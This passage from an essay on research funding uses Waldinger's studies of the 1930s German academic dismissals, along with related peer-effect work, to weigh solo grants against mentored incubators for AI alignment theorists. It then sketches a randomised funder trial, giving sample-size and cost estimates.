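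Waldinger collected data on all 690 people who received a mathematics doctorate from a German university between 1923 and 1938. He measured each department's quality by how often later researchers cited the papers its professors had written before the dismissals. He then compared changes in students' outcomes at departments that lost good professors with changes elsewhere. Average quality rose at some departments because they had lost weak professors, so he could study changes in both directions.

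Faculty quality mattered a great deal. A rise of one standard deviation, a common measure of how widely departments differ, had these effects:

| Outcome | Average for all students | Effect of better faculty |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24% | +13 percentage points |
| Became a full professor | 19% | +10 percentage points |
| Had any lifetime citations in mathematics journals | 30% | +16 percentage points |
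| Number of lifetime citations | 11.2 | +6.3 |

Because the students graduated so long ago, Waldinger could follow their whole careers, which no study of alignment theorists could do today. Emigration and the later restrictions on Jewish students might have distorted his results, but the results hardly changed when he left out the students he classified as Jewish.

The study isolates the combined effect of mentor and institution quality, because a department average includes the supervisor, the other lecturers, the seminars and the contacts that come with a famous place. Times Higher Education's *A lesson from history* (2010) reported that the dismissals did the most harm to the careers of students whose own supervisors had been highly cited, which suggests that supervision accounts for much of the effect.

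Mathematics in the 1930s resembles agent foundations more closely than modern biology does. It needed no laboratory, its results were proofs, and only about 11% of the professors' papers had more than one author. The study is therefore the best available evidence that newcomers to theory benefit from a good senior person.

Waldinger's finding may still not carry over to alignment. German mathematicians agreed on what a good theorem was, so a leading professor could steer a student towards a problem worth solving. Alignment theorists disagree about which problems matter, so a confident mentor could steer a student the wrong way. Some of the outcomes may also reflect reputation, since a famous supervisor's letter helps a student become a professor whether or not the student's mathematics is better. Waldinger compared students in better and worse departments, so he could not measure what happens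 to someone who never had a department. Losing a supervisor halfway through a thesis is also more disruptive than planning from the start to work alone.

### Losing colleagues

Scientists who kept their posts also lost colleagues in the same dismissals. Waldinger (2008), in *Peer Effects in Science*, asked whether they then published less, or less influential work. He used records of every physicist, chemist and mathematician at the German universities from 1925 to 1938. The government dismissed 13.6% of the physicists and 13.1% of the chemists within two years.

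He found that losing members of the same department had no detectable effect on a scientist's output, whether he measured how many had gone or how good they were. Losing department colleagues in the same specialty had no detectable effect either. But when a scientist lost a co-author of average quality, output fell by about 12.5% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry, and losing a better co-author reduced it more. The effect came entirely from partnerships active in the four years before the dismissals. Losing a first-rate partner reduced the scientist's output even on papers written without that partner.

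The published version, *Peer effects in science* (Waldinger, 2012), concluded that even very good scientists did not make the people around them more productive. This goes against the usual case for shared offices and research hubs, and suggests that being in the same building matters much less than having a collaborator.

Waldinger could not answer the most interesting question for theorists, how losing a co-author affects them, because the mathematicians in his study wrote too few joint papers. He found no effect from department colleagues, but mathematicians may have depended on people who read their drafts and never appeared as authors.

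Bosquet, Combes and colleagues found a different result in France, where a national contest determined where some academics worked. When they looked at narrow groups defined by specialty, sex and age, they found that colleagues affected one another, including colleagues who never wrote papers together. Men benefited a great deal from other men, and the effects were about half as large for every other combination of men and women. A department-wide average could hide benefits that flow only between people close in age and interests, and the members of an incubator cohort fit that description better than the members of a German physics department.

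Waldinger's work on colleagues isolates the effect of sharing a workplace for people who are already trained. The scientists who stayed had a doctorate, a post and correspondents elsewhere. Most also kept most of their colleagues, so losing one in seven is a mild test of isolation. The work can't show how a person with no department would do.

The two sets of findings fit together if researchers need different things at different stages. A summary of *Peer Effects in Science* drew that conclusion, suggesting that a local department matters much more to young researchers who don't yet know people outside it. In alignment, this would mean that a beginner needs a mentor, and an established theorist needs one or two close collaborators, who could be in another city. This is consistent with some of what is known about solo theorists, since Wentworth worked with David Lorell and Kosoy with Alexander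 Appel. But those two pairs were picked for their success, and nobody has studied the theorists who had a partner and still made no progress.

### Using records that already exist

Funders could learn something from past decisions before paying for a new study. The LTFF raised its bar in late 2022, so applicants who had just cleared the old bar may have been very similar to those it rejected a few months later. Someone with access to the files could identify both groups, remove the names and find out what each person did over the next few years.

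This would estimate what a grant adds compared with no grant, which no published account does, but it would not compare solo grants with incubators. The collapse of FTX also affected the rest of the field, so applicants refused in 2023 had fewer other places to look for money than those refused in early 2022 would have had. That would tend to make the grants look more valuable than they were in normal times.

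Such a study would need applicants' consent or strict privacy rules. It also depends on the LTFF keeping its records, which could become harder to use because the fund is closing.

### A trial that funders could run now

Randomly assigning people to the two routes would remove most of the problems above. Nobody needs to randomise the strongest applicants, whom a funder will want to support anyway, or the weakest, whom it will refuse. The useful group is in the middle, where managers disagree or are unsure. A trial comparing a grant alone with a grant plus a mentor could work like this:

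1. The application form asks people whether they will accept random assignment and a review of their work later on.
2. Managers score applications as usual and set aside the borderline ones.
3. The funder pairs applicants with similar experience. In each pair, a coin toss decides who gets a stipend alone and who gets the same stipend with a mentor.
4. The mentor talks to the researcher for an hour a week and comments on drafts but does not choose the topic.
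5. Before anyone starts, the funder publishes the questions that the judges will answer, such as whether the work found a real problem in an existing idea or produced a definition that others could use.
6. After three years each person submits up to five pieces of work, including unpublished notes. Judges from different schools of thought score them without knowing the authors' names or which group they belonged to.
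7. The analysis keeps everyone in the group they started in, including those who quit, changed fields or found a mentor on their own.

The last step is to decide how to count people who use both routes. If a researcher in the solo group later joins MATS, their results still count toward the solo group. The trial therefore measures the effect of offering a mentor, which will be smaller than the effect of mentoring if solo grantees find help for themselves.

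The submission limit in step 6 comes from HHMI, which asks investigators for their five best papers at renewal. The limit stops people from winning by submitting more work and gives someone with one good theorem a fair chance.

Scoring quality on a scale requires far fewer people than counting rare successes. To detect a difference of half a standard deviation with 80% power, the trial would need about 63 people in each group. But judges disagree about theory, and if half the variation in a single judge's scores were noise, the trial would need twice as many people. Averaging the scores of three such judges would bring the number down to about 84 in each group. With only 20 people in each group, even a trial with perfect judges would reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations or more, which is larger than most funders would expect from an hour of conversation a week.

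Recruitment would be the hardest part. At the LTFF's former rate of about 13 theory grants a year, finding 126 theorists would take nearly ten years. Several funders could pool their borderline applicants, or a trial could include everyone doing independent alignment research and analyze theorists separately. The LTFF made 263 grants of all kinds in the year to March 2023, so the second option could fill a trial in a year or two, but it would provide less evidence about theory.

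Money is a smaller obstacle to the trial than it seems. Stipends of $60,000 for 126 people would cost about $7.6 million. The LTFF's successor could not pay for the trial alone, since EA Funds put its seed grant at about $1 million, but a group of funders would already be giving much of this money to similar people. The main extra cost is mentoring. An hour a week for 63 people comes to about 3,150 hours a year, which at an assumed $150 an hour is about $470,000, or 6% of the stipends. Finding about 20 experienced theorists willing to mentor three people each could be harder than paying them.

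Funders have some of the necessary expertise. According to EA Funds, Loïc Watine, who has directed it since January 2026, was previously chief research and policy officer at Innovations for Poverty Action, a nonprofit best known for randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes.

Anonymous review would be imperfect in so small a field, because judges may recognise a theorist's notation or favourite examples. Judges who recognise an author should withdraw from reviewing that author's work. They should also guess which group each remaining author was in, so that the analysts can check whether the guesses were better than chance. Three years may also be too soon to compare the groups. HHMI's scientists were not yet ahead by then, so the judges should score both groups again after six or seven years, whatever the first round finds.
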